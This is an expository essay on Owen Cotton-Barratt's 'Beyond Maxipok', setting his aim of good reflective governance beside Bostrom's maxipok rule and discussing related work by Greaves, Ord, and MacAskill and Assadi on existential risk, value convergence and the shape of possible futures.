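# Owen Cotton-Barratt's "Beyond Maxipok": good reflective governance as a second aim beside avoiding existential catastrophe

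## Bostrom's maxipok rule and what the essay adds to it

"Beyond Maxipok" is a short essay about how people alive today can best improve the far future. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had earlier worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, posted it on 15 March 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out, by evidence and argument, how to do the most good. He argues that avoiding existential catastrophe over the coming centuries is not enough for a good long-term future. If things turn out great, he thinks it will almost certainly be because someone reflected well and acted on what they learned. He concludes that people should work now to prepare the world for such reflection, as well as to prevent catastrophe.

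The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "maxipok", short for "maximise the probability of an OK outcome", as a rule for people who want to help humankind as a whole. Cotton-Barratt calls his own aim a complement to the rule.

### The rule and its terms

Bostrom (2013) gives the fullest statement of the maxipok rule in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. The rule is to maximize "the probability of an 'OK outcome'", which he defines as "any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe", so its clarity depends on how clearly existential catastrophe is defined.

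*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) had introduced that idea a decade earlier. In the 2013 paper, an existential risk is one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". An existential catastrophe happens when such a risk comes true. Under the second half of the definition, which is important here, humanity could live on for a billion years and still have suffered an existential catastrophe, if at some point it permanently lost the chance of becoming anything much better.

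Bostrom sorts the possibilities by whether and how humanity reaches technological maturity, meaning economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. Humanity might go extinct first. It might survive but never reach maturity, for instance because civilisation collapses and does not recover; he calls this permanent stagnation. Or it might reach maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", meaning that only a small part of the possible value ever comes about and nobody can feasibly put this right afterwards. His example of such a flawed realization is a world in which machines without consciousness replace biological minds, leaving no one to enjoy the wealth of a capable civilisation. For completeness he adds subsequent ruination, in which a mature civilisation starts well and later wrecks its prospects, though he thinks all we can do about that now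 is help to get the start right.

Whether a future is dismally flawed, unlike whether humanity has gone extinct, depends on what is valuable, and Bostrom admits that we may be confused about this. He gives an example that already contains much of Cotton-Barratt's worry, in which a perfectly reliable genie offers humanity any wish for its future. Bostrom says that even if everyone agreed on a wish, an existential risk would remain, because we might unwisely choose a future that only looks like the best one at the time.

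### Why existential risk came first

The case for the rule rests on expected value, which is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives has an expected value of a thousand lives. When the value of one outcome is enormous, even a tiny change in its probability can affect the expected value more than all the other outcomes combined.

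Bostrom first made this point in his 2003 article "Astronomical Waste". He begins by arguing for haste, because every second that humanity delays settling the stars, it loses the resources for a vast number of possible lives, over ten trillion by his most conservative count. But galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that we could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. Cutting the risk of losing everything by one percentage point gains about a hundredth of the whole, which for a future of a billion years is ten million years, far more than we could gain by avoiding delay. As MacAskill and Assadi (2026) note in *Beyond Existential Risk*, Bostrom concluded that for utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

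In the 2013 paper, Bostrom repeated the calculation with deliberately modest assumptions. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, it could support at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth 10⁸ lives in expectation, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. Including space settlement and minds that run on computers raises the number of possible lives to 10⁵².

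These results rest on assumptions that many people reject. Bostrom assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person already exists. He granted in "Astronomical Waste" that someone who cares only about people who exist now, or who will exist anyway, would have to weigh safety against speed, because delay deprives existing people of their chance to see the benefits. The argument was still very influential among longtermists. MacAskill and Assadi define strong longtermism as the view that long-term effects are what matter most about today's most important decisions. They describe it as a natural thought that anyone who accepts this view should work only on existential risk.

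Bostrom's own claim was more modest. "At best", he wrote, maxipok is "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion", since there are moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. He wanted an aid to setting priorities because unrestricted altruism is too scarce to waste on projects that achieve little. He also distinguished maxipok from maximin, the principle of choosing the action with the best worst case. We can never rule out extinction altogether, so a follower of maximin would always have to act as if the world were about to end. He acknowledged, in a passage that MacAskill and Assadi quote, that the concept of existential risk is most useful when the likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful when the division is less sharp. MacAskill and Assadi attack a stronger principle than Bostrom's rule of thumb, namely that existential risk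 should be the sole priority. That is a fair target, since people have used maxipok in this way.

### Existential hope

Cotton-Barratt had been looking for something to set beside existential risk since at least 2015, when he and the philosopher Toby Ord wrote a short technical report, *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. The report starts with a totalitarian regime that takes over the world, watches everyone and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last humans die. If existential catastrophe means extinction, the catastrophe happens at the eruption. Bostrom's definition more accurately dates it to the regime's takeover, when the worst of the damage was done.

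Then they change the story so that humanity has a slight chance of escape, which creates a problem for Bostrom's definition. If the takeover doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out the kind of event we want to prevent. If it does count, and people later break free, the loss of potential was never permanent.

Their solution is to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". If a free civilisation's future is worth 100, the regime's future is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 1%, the takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 1. If the regime later removes any chance of escape, expected value falls from 1 to 0, which is a second existential catastrophe. If people escape instead, expected value rises from 1 back to 100.

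Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an upward jump like this an existential eucatastrophe, after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. The origin of life may have been one. They call the chance of such an event existential hope, and they think we should seek it just as we try to avoid catastrophe. They add that some people are already doing so by steering towards a world that is well prepared for whatever comes. The 2024 essay reads like a long elaboration of that remark.

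Hilary Greaves, another Oxford philosopher, accepts most of this but doubts that the new concept does much work. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that "potential", on the best understanding of the word, comes to the same thing as expected value. If potential meant the value of the best future still possible, a dictatorship with a 1% escape hatch would leave it untouched, which cannot be right. Her preferred definition also fixes how to measure the loss. Leaving aside her further condition that the loss be permanent, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

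E[V] − E_C[V] > α (E[V] − E_X[V])

where E[V] is the expected value of the future on the available evidence, E_C[V] is what it would be if C happened, E_X[V] is what it would be if humanity went painlessly extinct at once, and α is a large fraction, perhaps 50% or 90%. Only the changes that C would cause count. If people living under a dictatorship discover that it can never fall, the discovery is terrible news, but the catastrophe happened earlier.

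Greaves grants that "eucatastrophe" is a handy word for describing an unlikely escape. She regards it as an open question whether there are any plausible eucatastrophes that people could make more likely, and what that would take. She also finds the supposed link between eucatastrophe and being well prepared "obscure". If more danger lies ahead, preparing for it is simply an indirect way of reducing existential risk.

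She supports this with a small model. Suppose that the future would be far better with some state of affairs S than without it, and that the future without S would still be far better than extinction. As an illustration, let these three outcomes be worth 100, 10 and 0. If S has an even chance, expected value is 55. Bringing S about would raise that by 45, which is a eucatastrophe, and ruling S out would lower it by 45, which is a catastrophe. Making S more likely therefore reduces existential risk and raises existential hope at once. The equivalence fails when S is very unlikely or nearly certain. At a 2% chance, expected value is 11.8, so bringing S about would raise it by 88.2, while permanently losing S would lower it by only 1.8. The equivalence can also fail if a catastrophe has to be an event, because the world might never reach S even though no particular event ruled it out.

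### What Cotton-Barratt adds

Cotton-Barratt uses "good reflective governance" to mean a world that can find its own way to something great. Such a world is an S of this kind, which raises the question of whether a follower of maxipok needs the essay.

Bostrom came close to stating this second aim himself. In a part of his 2013 paper headed "Keeping our options alive", he says that since we may not know what would count as a big win for humanity, there is great value in preserving, and if possible improving, our ability to recognise value and steer accordingly. He wants to reach a state with much better knowledge and judgement, more ability to coordinate globally, more technology and resources, and values that have not decayed along the way. But he concludes that to get there, we must prevent existential catastrophe. He uses this state to justify maxipok and doesn't make reaching it a separate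 aim.

On the widest reading of maxipok, settling for a mediocre world counts as drastically destroying our potential, so the rule already forbids it, and good reflective governance is something a follower of the rule should pursue. The drawback of this reading is that an "OK" outcome has to be very good. Most people had also used the concept of existential risk more narrowly, and Bostrom himself complained that most discussion of it dealt only with extinction.

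Cotton-Barratt reads the rule more narrowly, as advice to make sure that things still look OK at the furthest point we can foresee, some centuries from now. On this reading the second aim adds something to maxipok, because a world could reach that point with every option open and still be no good at deciding what to do next. In Greaves's model, how much it adds depends on how likely the world is to become good at reflection by default. The less likely this is, the less expected value is lost if it doesn't happen, so the failure hardly counts as a catastrophe and maxipok covers less of the second aim. If the chance is near even, the essay mostly redirects attention within the old rule, which would still be useful given where attention had been going.

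Cotton-Barratt writes that his thinking on the subject had been incomplete for years, and that he had several times sent people links to private documents before he decided to tidy it up and publish something. On the same day he posted "Moral ~realism", mostly written two years before, in which he argues that a fair share of possible minds, including ours, might arrive at roughly the same values after enough reflection, whether or not there are moral facts in the philosopher's sense. "AI strategy given the need for good reflection" followed on 18 March and discusses what the two earlier posts would imply for artificial intelligence if they are broadly right. "Beyond Maxipok" leaves AI out. Cotton-Barratt thinks AI is very important in practice, but he wanted to keep the parts of the argument that depend on particular forecasts separate from the rest.

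The essay drew little direct response. An archived copy of *Long reflection*, the forum's page on the idea that humanity should spend a long period working out what is of value, lists the essay with 49 points and two comments, and the AI post with 40 points and one comment. It also lists an October 2023 post on a related question, "The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed", with 138 points and seven comments. In one of the two comments on "Beyond Maxipok", a reader pointed out that technical barriers might stop humanity at any of several stages of space settlement, and asked whether good reflective governance would get us a high share of what is technically achievable. In the other, Cotton-Barratt replied that it should get us a large fraction, though quite possibly not all of it.

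## How good the future could be, and why great outcomes would need good decisions

"Beyond Maxipok" begins with a drawing of how likely Cotton-Barratt thinks various futures are. He stacks all the possible worlds from best to worst, gives each a height proportional to its probability, and plots its goodness along the horizontal axis. He judges goodness by some broadly consequentialist view that he might accept after reflection, meaning one that ranks worlds by how well things turn out. He doesn't intend the drawing to be precise, but he tentatively stands by its main features.

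### Five kinds of future

| Kind of future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Great | Reasonable | Far above almost everything else, and roughly equal from one great future to another |
| Fine | Reasonable | Positive, but small beside a great future |
| Non-future | Reasonable | Close to zero |
| Bad | Reasonable | Negative, but small beside a hellish future |
| Hellish | Small | Very bad |

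Human extinction leads to a non-future. A fine future could be pleasant for everyone in it and still fall short of a great one. If a great civilisation would fill much of the reachable universe with good lives, a happy civilisation that never left the solar system would be only fine.

Cotton-Barratt doesn't explain why hellish futures would be unlikely. A reader of MacAskill and Assadi's paper suggested that they are unlikely because people who can end their lives will seldom go on living lives worse than death. On this view, the main danger is someone who creates suffering on purpose, as a threat.

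Cotton-Barratt also gives a little probability to futures worth a moderate fraction of a great or a hellish one. These are mostly worlds where groups with different values have divided up the reachable universe. He thinks trade between the groups makes such outcomes fairly unlikely, and sets them aside. If he is right, the expected value of the future depends almost entirely on the chances of great and hellish futures.

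### Why chance would not be enough

His explanation for this shape can be put as five steps.

1. To get near the best future open to us, people must make a lot of decisions correctly.
2. They are vanishingly unlikely to get all of these right, or nearly all, by chance.
3. So in a great future, some process must be making good decisions systematically.
4. A process that good will probably get almost everything right, and its world will be close to the best.
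5. It is not vanishingly unlikely that such a process will take charge, so great futures have a fair probability.

He adds that the value of these well-run worlds probably grows in proportion to their resources. Since delay loses only a small share of those resources, he expects all the great worlds to be about equally good, though he says this may not hold.

An invented example illustrates the first three steps. Suppose a great future depends on twenty independent yes-or-no decisions, and one mistake is enough to spoil it. People who toss a coin each time have a one-in-a-million chance of success. If they are right 90% of the time, their chance is 12%, and at 99% it is 82%. A reliable process can therefore make a great future likely even when many decisions must all go right.

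The example assumes that a single error ruins the whole. If each of the twenty decisions instead controlled a twentieth of the value, people deciding by coin toss would secure half of it on average, and most futures would fall in the middle of the scale. The essay asserts without argument that the best futures are fragile in this way. Another reader of MacAskill and Assadi's paper shared the assumption, reasoning that many considerations could each lower the value of the future and that missing even a few might leave it close to worthless.

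Step 3 is also less secure than it looks, because people without a reliable process still don't choose at random. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi point out that almost no way of arranging matter makes a working car, yet General Motors makes cars. People can produce things that would almost never arise by chance if they are trying to make them. But this reasoning would favour a great future only if enough people were trying to bring one about and had a sound idea of what it was.

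A process can also decide well without being reflective. A group whose present values happened to be right could just act on them. We would need a lot of luck to be that group, which is presumably why Cotton-Barratt moves so easily from good decisions to good reflection. He repeated the claim in March 2025 in *Owen Cotton-Barratt's Quick takes*, the forum's page for his short notes. He wrote that near-optimal futures come from having a good reflective process in charge, and that there is a sort of race to put one in charge before a bad one.

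The philosopher William MacAskill has estimated a quantity related to step 5, the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of what it might be. According to a passage that Wei Dai quotes in a forum discussion, he first put it at less than 1%, later raised it to nearly 10%, and then settled on 5–10%. That would fit Cotton-Barratt's drawing if one surviving future in ten or twenty were great and the rest were worth little. But the estimate would be the same if almost every surviving future reached 5–10% of the possible value, so it supports Cotton-Barratt's view that survival isn't enough but can't confirm the shape of his distribution.

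### Would good processes agree?

Step 4 requires more than competence, because two processes could both reason very well and still arrive at different goals. A world that was great by the standards of one might then be mediocre by the standards of the other. Cotton-Barratt says he mostly accepts some version of the convergent morality thesis, which he defends in "Moral ~realism".

The thesis is that some non-tiny fraction of possible minds, including ours, would want roughly the same things if they had full information and reflected for a long time (their "extrapolated volition"). Cotton-Barratt gives this a probability of about 75%, up from 60% in his first draft, and says the figure is not robust.

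His main evidence is how reflection seems to work in humans. People who think hard about a moral question often reach answers, and find arguments for them, that would have persuaded their former selves. When smart people have thought about a subject for a long time, he is more inclined to move towards their views than to expect them to move towards his. If he were handing someone "the keys to the universe", he would care less about their current moral opinions than about whether they would seriously try to find out what was right and then do it. He holds these intuitions more strongly about ethics than about aesthetics, but less securely than about mathematics. He also holds them more strongly for cultures close to his own, and he knows distant ones mostly from reading past philosophers.

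Tom Davidson, commenting on the post, thought this evidence showed only that humans share some moral assumptions and some methods for making progress. The overlap might be too small for full convergence. It might also come from conformism, in which case we should expect no agreement with societies we have never met.

Academic philosophers have had a similar dispute. Michael Smith argued in 1994 that moral argument tends to bring people to agree, which gives us reason to expect that fully rational people's desires would converge. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* objects that moral views can converge for reasons unrelated to rational debate, so anyone who uses the historical trend as evidence must first show that rational debate caused it. Unlike Smith, Cotton-Barratt doesn't need moral truths to explain the trend, but he does need reflection to have caused it, because agreement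 that comes from conquest or fashion is little evidence of where long reflection would lead.

He takes more seriously the possibility that we can derive some of morality by reasoning while the rest is arbitrary. Imagine one society that values paperclips above everything and another that values staples. Both would probably arrive at rules against stealing, because such rules help any society to reach its goals, but they would never agree about stationery. Human morality might be like this, since much of it grew up in the service of producing more humans. Cotton-Barratt suspects that this purpose was scaffolding, which we discard as we reflect. If so, he sees three possibilities:

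- **No lasting convergence (40%).** People's views come closer together for a while as they reflect, but in the end each person wants something significantly different.
- **Convergence among humans only (15%).** Many people who try to be moral and reflective end up agreeing, for reasons peculiar to our species.
- **Wider convergence (45%).** Some alien minds would agree as well, perhaps those that also evolved in societies.

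He gives the middle case the lowest probability because it is the most complicated. It requires human minds to be specially close to one another, whereas each of the other cases applies one pattern to all minds. These figures fit only loosely with his 75%. Only the third case, at 45%, clearly satisfies the thesis, since humans are a tiny share of possible minds. But these probabilities assume he is right about the scaffolding, and he also allows for another route to agreement, described below.

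For practical purposes he would discount the first case heavily. If even his future self would want something different from what he would want today, the world is unlikely to end up close to his ideal whatever he does, so less is at stake. He gives no figure for the discount, but if he counted the case at a tenth of its probability, the three cases would have weights of about 6%, 23% and 70%. Some form of convergence would then dominate his decisions, even though he thinks it only 60% likely.

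One reader made four objections to the discount. First, people's final views might still be correlated with their present views and culture. Second, people might be partly selfish, which would keep a person's present and future selves closer in what they want than two strangers would be. Third, people who never agreed could still get most of what they wanted through trade, or one side could win control of most of the future. Fourth, whether minds converge is a matter of logic, not chance, so the usual way of weighing risks may not apply. Cotton-Barratt called the fourth objection "a great point". In response to the others, he agreed that he might have personal reasons to prefer some outcomes, and conceded that in a world without convergence, his distribution of futures "should actually look quite different". He said he hadn't explored that case properly because in some sense he didn't believe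 in it.

This is a large concession, since he gives this case a 40% probability. If people with different values strike deals, many futures will give each of them a fair part of what they want, which puts probability in the region that his drawing leaves nearly empty.

Trade is also his other route to agreement. Some philosophers think minds that can never communicate could still bargain, if each works out what the others would accept and acts on it. Many minds might come to share an aim this way. A commenter replied that this is a compromise between minds that have failed to converge. Cotton-Barratt wasn't sure, because knowing about the other minds might affect a mind's own reflection, and he doubted that convergence and trade can be clearly separated.

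Cotton-Barratt says the essay's conclusions hold even if good processes would reach different answers, as long as we are now roughly indifferent between those processes. If we can't tell which of several adequate processes we would eventually side with, we have reason to want one of them in charge, but not to fight over which one.

That works as a guide to what to aim for, but it leaves open how much the aim is worth. Suppose ten adequate processes lead to ten different worlds, each ideal by one standard and worthless by the other nine. We could be indifferent between them and still expect only a tenth of the value of a great future. With this fallback, step 4 holds only if there is a weaker kind of convergence, in which adequate processes all lead to worlds that are fairly good by our own eventual standards.

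### Do futures fall into two clusters?

MacAskill and Assadi examine a view they call Dichotomy, which is starker than Cotton-Barratt's. It says that the difference our descendants make to the value of the universe will almost certainly be either close to zero or very high, and that nothing we do can bring about an outcome in between. If so, and if outcomes within each of these two groups differ little in value, the only way to do much good is to make a high-value outcome more likely. They consider three defences of Dichotomy and reject them all.

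One argument is that any civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1% of the possible value will gradually improve until it achieves 90%. A possible counterexample is an immortal dictator with power over the whole world, who might learn what is good and not care, or take steps to avoid finding out.

A more careful version of the defence relies on people becoming rich. Suppose that someone's satisfaction is ln(x) + 0.001y, where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on doing good. If they have 1,000 units or less, they spend everything on themselves. If they have a million, they still spend only 1,000 on themselves and use the other 99.9% to do good. So even weak moral motives could direct most of a very rich civilisation's resources. But some selfish desires don't fade with wealth, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to collect stars as a hobby. People may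 also be wrong about what is good, and spend the money on ever more temples to their god.

In reply to the last point, a reader argued that people who want to do whatever turns out to be right should come to agree as they pool their evidence. Pooling evidence wouldn't bring agreement if one person simply wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows. The theorems behind the reply also assume that people have the same prior probabilities, but those priors are much of what people disagree about.

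None of this contradicts Cotton-Barratt, who never says that survival leads to a great future. The dictator's world is one of his fine or bad futures, and he wants good reflection because such worlds are possible.

The next defence does threaten step 1 of Cotton-Barratt's argument, because it implies that a near-best future is easy to reach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are free and wonderfully happy, living on a restored Earth or beyond it if they choose. Most of us would choose a guarantee of this over a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. That suggests that value has an upper limit and that this world is already a good part of the way to it. If so, a society could make plenty of mistakes and still do nearly as well as possible.

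MacAskill and Assadi raise several difficulties for the view that value has an upper limit. The limit has to be low enough for most futures to approach it, but high enough that we haven't reached it already. If the universe contains vast populations elsewhere, anything we add is a tiny share of the total, so value rises almost in proportion to what we add and we should act much as if it had no limit. Badness also seems to have no limit, since a hell ten times larger seems about ten times worse. If goodness stops at about the level of the utopia while badness grows with the resources devoted to it, then with some 10²² star systems within reach, even a minuscule chance of the worst future makes human survival bad in expectation, and the view no longer supports maxipok.

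The remaining defence is that the best uses of resources are enormously better than almost all the other likely ones. MacAskill and Assadi make this precise by asking whether ordinary worthwhile uses produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value per unit of resources as near-best ones. Cotton-Barratt's gap between fine and great futures may depend on a similar difference in value.

The evidence on whether value can reach extreme heights is thin and mixed. In one survey, more than half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that it might. But our senses tend to register the logarithm of a stimulus, and most people would probably prefer ten years as good as the best moments of their lives to a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, which both suggest that value levels off.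 There was no evolutionary pressure to make human joy as intense as it could be, though, so our own experience may be a poor guide. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about whether value levels off.

Their main objection to Dichotomy applies even if the best uses of resources are vastly better than all others. Different groups may control different parts of space, and if star systems are easy to defend, this division could last indefinitely. The future could then have any value from 0 to 100% of the maximum, in proportion to the share of space held by the people who use it best.

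Cotton-Barratt set this case aside because of trade, and he gave an example of how trade could help in his reply to a comment on "Beyond Maxipok". On some views, the most valuable plan is to save energy until the universe is colder and the same energy can run more computation. If others want to use our own galaxy now, the two sides could agree to use this galaxy and save all the rest, and people who care about total value would lose almost nothing. But trade works less well between people who want the same resources for incompatible ends. If one side wants as many paperclips as possible and the other wants as many staples as possible, half the universe is worth only half as much to each side as the whole.

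A reader suggested that division might support Dichotomy. With a thousand independent territories, each with a 10% chance of being run in the best way, the total would almost always be between 7% and 13% of the maximum. Surviving futures would then have similar value, but that value could still change. If something we did now raised each territory's chance from 10% to 11%, the expected total would rise by a tenth. The reader thought the average would be hard to influence. If so, avoiding extinction would matter most.

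MacAskill and Assadi's other general objection is that we should be uncertain about all of this. Suppose we give equal credence to a view on which the future is worth either 0 or 100 and to another on which every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. There is then a 40% chance of a value between 10 and 90, so our overall expectation isn't dichotomous. It could still be dichotomous in effect if the stakes were far higher on the first view. But anyone who gives a view more weight because of its stakes must also consider views on which the best uses are a hundred thousand or ten billion times better than the rest. Unless their credence in such views falls fast enough as the stakes rise, the most extreme view will always dominate. Cotton-Barratt's discount for non-convergence also gives more weight to cases where more is at stake, but his reason, that we could achieve less without convergence,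 is easier to defend.

### What partial improvements are worth

If futures don't divide neatly in two, improving a future in which humanity survives can be worth as much as making survival more likely. MacAskill and Assadi separate the two effects. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, let K be the expected value of the future if we do, and count a catastrophe as worth zero. Expected value is then P × K. An action x, compared with a baseline b in which we waste the time or money, changes it by

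(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

The first term, existential impact, is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second, trajectory impact, is the gain from making the future better if catastrophe doesn't happen.

They apply this to a choice about world government. Terrorists with advanced biological weapons create a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If the future without it is worth 1, the government's existential impact is +0.01 and its trajectory impact is −0.05, totalling −0.04. Maxipok still implies creating the government. With the other figure unchanged, the government would be worth having only if it reduced future value by less than 1%, or if the risk it removed were above 5%.

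The same formula shows why Cotton-Barratt's second aim could matter so much. Suppose a great future is worth 100 and a fine one 1, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving civilisation has a 10% chance of becoming great. K is then 10.9. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds about 0.11 to expected value, while raising a surviving civilisation's chance of greatness by one point adds about 0.79, roughly seven times as much. If the chance of greatness were already 50%, the ratio would fall to about 1.6. This comparison leaves out how hard each one-point gain would be to achieve.

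Cotton-Barratt finds Dichotomy implausible in the form that MacAskill and Assadi attack, and he doubts that Bostrom would have supported it. In a forum comment on their work, he suggests a weaker version that he finds much more intuitive. It concerns things we could lock in that would predictably affect the long-term value of civilisation and lead away from the best outcomes. He thinks most of these would leave us with less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had, and would therefore be existential catastrophes themselves. He accepts that there are exceptions, such as dividing the universe evenly between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't, but he thinks the pattern could still guide many of our actions.

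The weaker version rests on the same assumption as step 1, that one serious mistake can lose most of the value, and he offers no separate evidence for it. If it is right, though, a loss as small as the world government's 5% is unusual. A permanent authoritarian regime that reduces moral diversity could easily stop people from discovering their mistake, and the loss might then be 90% or more. At 90%, the total impact would be 0.01 − 0.90 = −0.89. The government would be an existential catastrophe, and under maxipok we should reject it.

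## Good reflective governance as a state the world could enter and keep

"Aim for great futures" is of little use as advice, because nobody alive now will see how everything turns out. Cotton-Barratt pictures the future as a landscape under fog that thickens with distance, and he marks two points in it.

The nearer point is the planning horizon, the limit of our normal ability to prepare for specific events. Cotton-Barratt says it is usually less than twenty years away, depending on the subject, the planner and the kind of plan. A government can stockpile vaccine against next winter's flu, but to prepare for the diseases of sixty years from now it has to do something broader, such as training more virologists.

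The foresight horizon is much further off. Beyond it, we mostly can't say anything meaningful about what our actions will do. Cotton-Barratt finds it hard to reason about anything more than a thousand years away, and thinks the horizon may be much closer than that.

Almost all the value of a great future lies past the foresight horizon. In an example from Greaves, someone helps a stranger across the road, which slightly changes who will exist in later generations, and a century later the result is a permanent totalitarian takeover. But refusing to help could just as easily have led to one, so this possibility gives us no reason to act either way. If all our actions were like this, the far future would be irrelevant to our choices.

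### Effects that last

Cotton-Barratt argues that some states of the world are very stable. If humanity goes extinct this century, we can be confident that it will still be extinct in a million years. (He mentions in a footnote that some other intelligent species might arise, but sets this aside.) He borrows the term "basin of attraction" from the study of systems that change over time. It means a set of states that a system tends not to leave once it has entered, as a marble tends to stay in a bowl. He regards existential catastrophe in general as such a basin.

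To see why stability matters, suppose there is a 10% chance each century, an invented figure, that someone reverses a reform. The reform then has a 35% chance of lasting a thousand years, but only about a 0.003% chance of lasting ten thousand. Extinction has almost no chance of reversal, so preventing it makes a difference however far into the future we look.

Cotton-Barratt understands the case for maxipok in the same way. If the effects of everything else wash out in expectation, we can at least make the world more likely to still be outside the catastrophe basin when it reaches the foresight horizon.

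In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi show that the argument for maxipok needs more than the permanence of extinction. If only extinction had permanent effects, the right rule would be to maximise the chance that some civilisation of human origin survives. That rule is narrower than maxipok, because it would give us no reason to prevent AI systems from killing everyone and carrying on without us, since their civilisation would be of human origin too. Maxipok is justified only if a permanent tyranny is also possible. But anyone who accepts that bad institutions could last forever will find it hard to rule out that good ones could too.

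### A process that keeps itself going

Cotton-Barratt proposes good reflective governance as a good basin. He defines it as a region in which the world's reflective processes and starting point are good enough for it to eventually reach something great. A world in this region needn't be great yet, and its people needn't know what greatness would consist of.

The process must also control the future, or be an early version of one that will. A group of wise philosophers would not be enough if everyone ignored them. A reader of MacAskill and Assadi's work similarly argued that most of the value of a future in which humanity survives depends on whether humanity has a comprehensive process of reflection and what share of resources people use as that process recommends.

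Cotton-Barratt expects good reflective governance to last because deciding well includes recognizing that later decisions matter too. By the standards of such a process, it will therefore be important to leave the future to successors who are at least as good at making decisions, and to avoid major traps along the way.

Suppose a process has a 10% chance of breaking down in its first century. If the risk stays at 10% per century, the process will almost certainly fail eventually. If the risk halves every century, the chance that it never fails is about 81%. So the state is a basin only if the process gets safer, and wanting to get safer doesn't guarantee this. A good process might lose a war, lose ground to rivals who spend no time on reflection, or misjudge its successors. "Beyond Maxipok" doesn't explain how the process would guard against these dangers.

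The definition also guarantees success, because a world counts as being in the basin only if it will eventually reach something great. Cotton-Barratt needs to show that the basin exists, that it is big enough to hit, and that people could tell what belongs in it. He has only an intuition about its size. He thinks it is "not vanishingly narrow", since he isn't too worried that other humans' values would turn out to be as alien to him as a desire for nothing but paperclips. He believes the basin requires certain principles of good thinking and some basic moral values, but says he doesn't know everything it requires.

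### The 2021 version of the idea

Cotton-Barratt had made a similar argument about ideas in a 2021 forum post. Belief systems that include an instruction to spread them have an advantage over those that don't. In some belief systems this instruction is an arbitrary addition, but in others it follows naturally from the rest. He thought it followed naturally from altruistic decision-making, because people who want to do good, and who are self-aware enough, will notice that the world would be better if more people made decisions as they do.

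He took a second mechanism from science, which can change a great deal without merely drifting because it gives people tools for finding and discarding false beliefs. Altruists who care enough about truth will likewise try to improve their beliefs about what does good. He concluded that a combination of altruism, truth-seeking and self-awareness should tend to spread and to correct itself. He warned that he hadn't spent much time checking this model against the facts.

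One commenter pointed out that most major religions also draw people in, often without this kind of reasoning, and have been far more successful than truth-seeking altruism, even though it has been around for thousands of years. The commenter then suggested a possible answer. Perhaps the truth-seeking tradition has done better than any religion, but we don't recognise it as a single tradition because truth-seekers keep changing their beliefs. Cotton-Barratt replied that he had never claimed truth-seeking altruism was obviously the strongest set of ideas in the long run, only that it had particular strengths, including its ability to correct itself, and a head start because many people already have altruistic preferences.

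That is a fair defence of the 2021 post, but the objection is more troubling for the 2024 essay, because ideas can attract some support without prevailing, and good reflective governance has to end up in charge. The success of religions suggests that other ideas may take control first. The objection is weaker once a good process is in control, because it would then have the means to protect itself.

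Another commenter thought science had spread largely because its usefulness is easy to see, and that scientific habits still take years of training. Cotton-Barratt agreed about the visible usefulness but said he had used science only as an example of self-correction, not of an idea that spreads because of the values it contains. If careful moral reflection is as hard to teach as science, and its benefits are harder to see, it won't spread far by itself, so people will have to build the institutions that support it.

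### Long reflection, viatopia and extrapolated volition

The closest older idea is the long reflection, which MacAskill and Ord promoted. Writing for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill describes it as a stable state in which humanity is safe from calamity and debates what the most flourishing society would be. Cotton-Barratt avoids the term because it suggests a separate phase of reflection before action. He thinks reflection might instead continue into the deep future as new questions come up, some of them local. For example, a civilisation spread over many star systems might face moral questions that nobody on Earth could have asked.

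MacAskill has since proposed a broader concept called viatopia, a halfway stage from which society is on track for one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future will look like. He compares it to a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open. The long reflection is one version of viatopia. Good reflective governance is another, or very nearly, since a world that has it is also on track for such a future before anyone knows what it will be. But MacAskill presents viatopia as a temporary stage, whereas Cotton-Barratt describes a way of making decisions that could last as long as civilisation does.

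Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004 as a standard for a superintelligent machine, which should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown closer together. Good reflective governance is instead a condition of the world, and a world could be in it without any such machine or agreed standard. Extrapolated volition still has a role in Cotton-Barratt's thinking, because he judges how good a future is by values that he might accept after reflection.

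### The paperclipper and the thoughtful dictatorship

The essay describes two cases that look like good reflective governance but aren't. In one, the world comes to be controlled by a thoughtful paperclipper, an agent that reasons very well and wants as many paperclips as possible. In the other, a dictatorship reflects on what to do but ultimately misses what is valuable. Cotton-Barratt thinks both are also basins and mostly lead to fine or bad futures.

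The paperclipper fails because of its starting point. It may be excellent at reflection, but it reflects to find better ways of making paperclips. Even if the convergence thesis is true, it covers only some possible minds, and the paperclipper may not be one of them.

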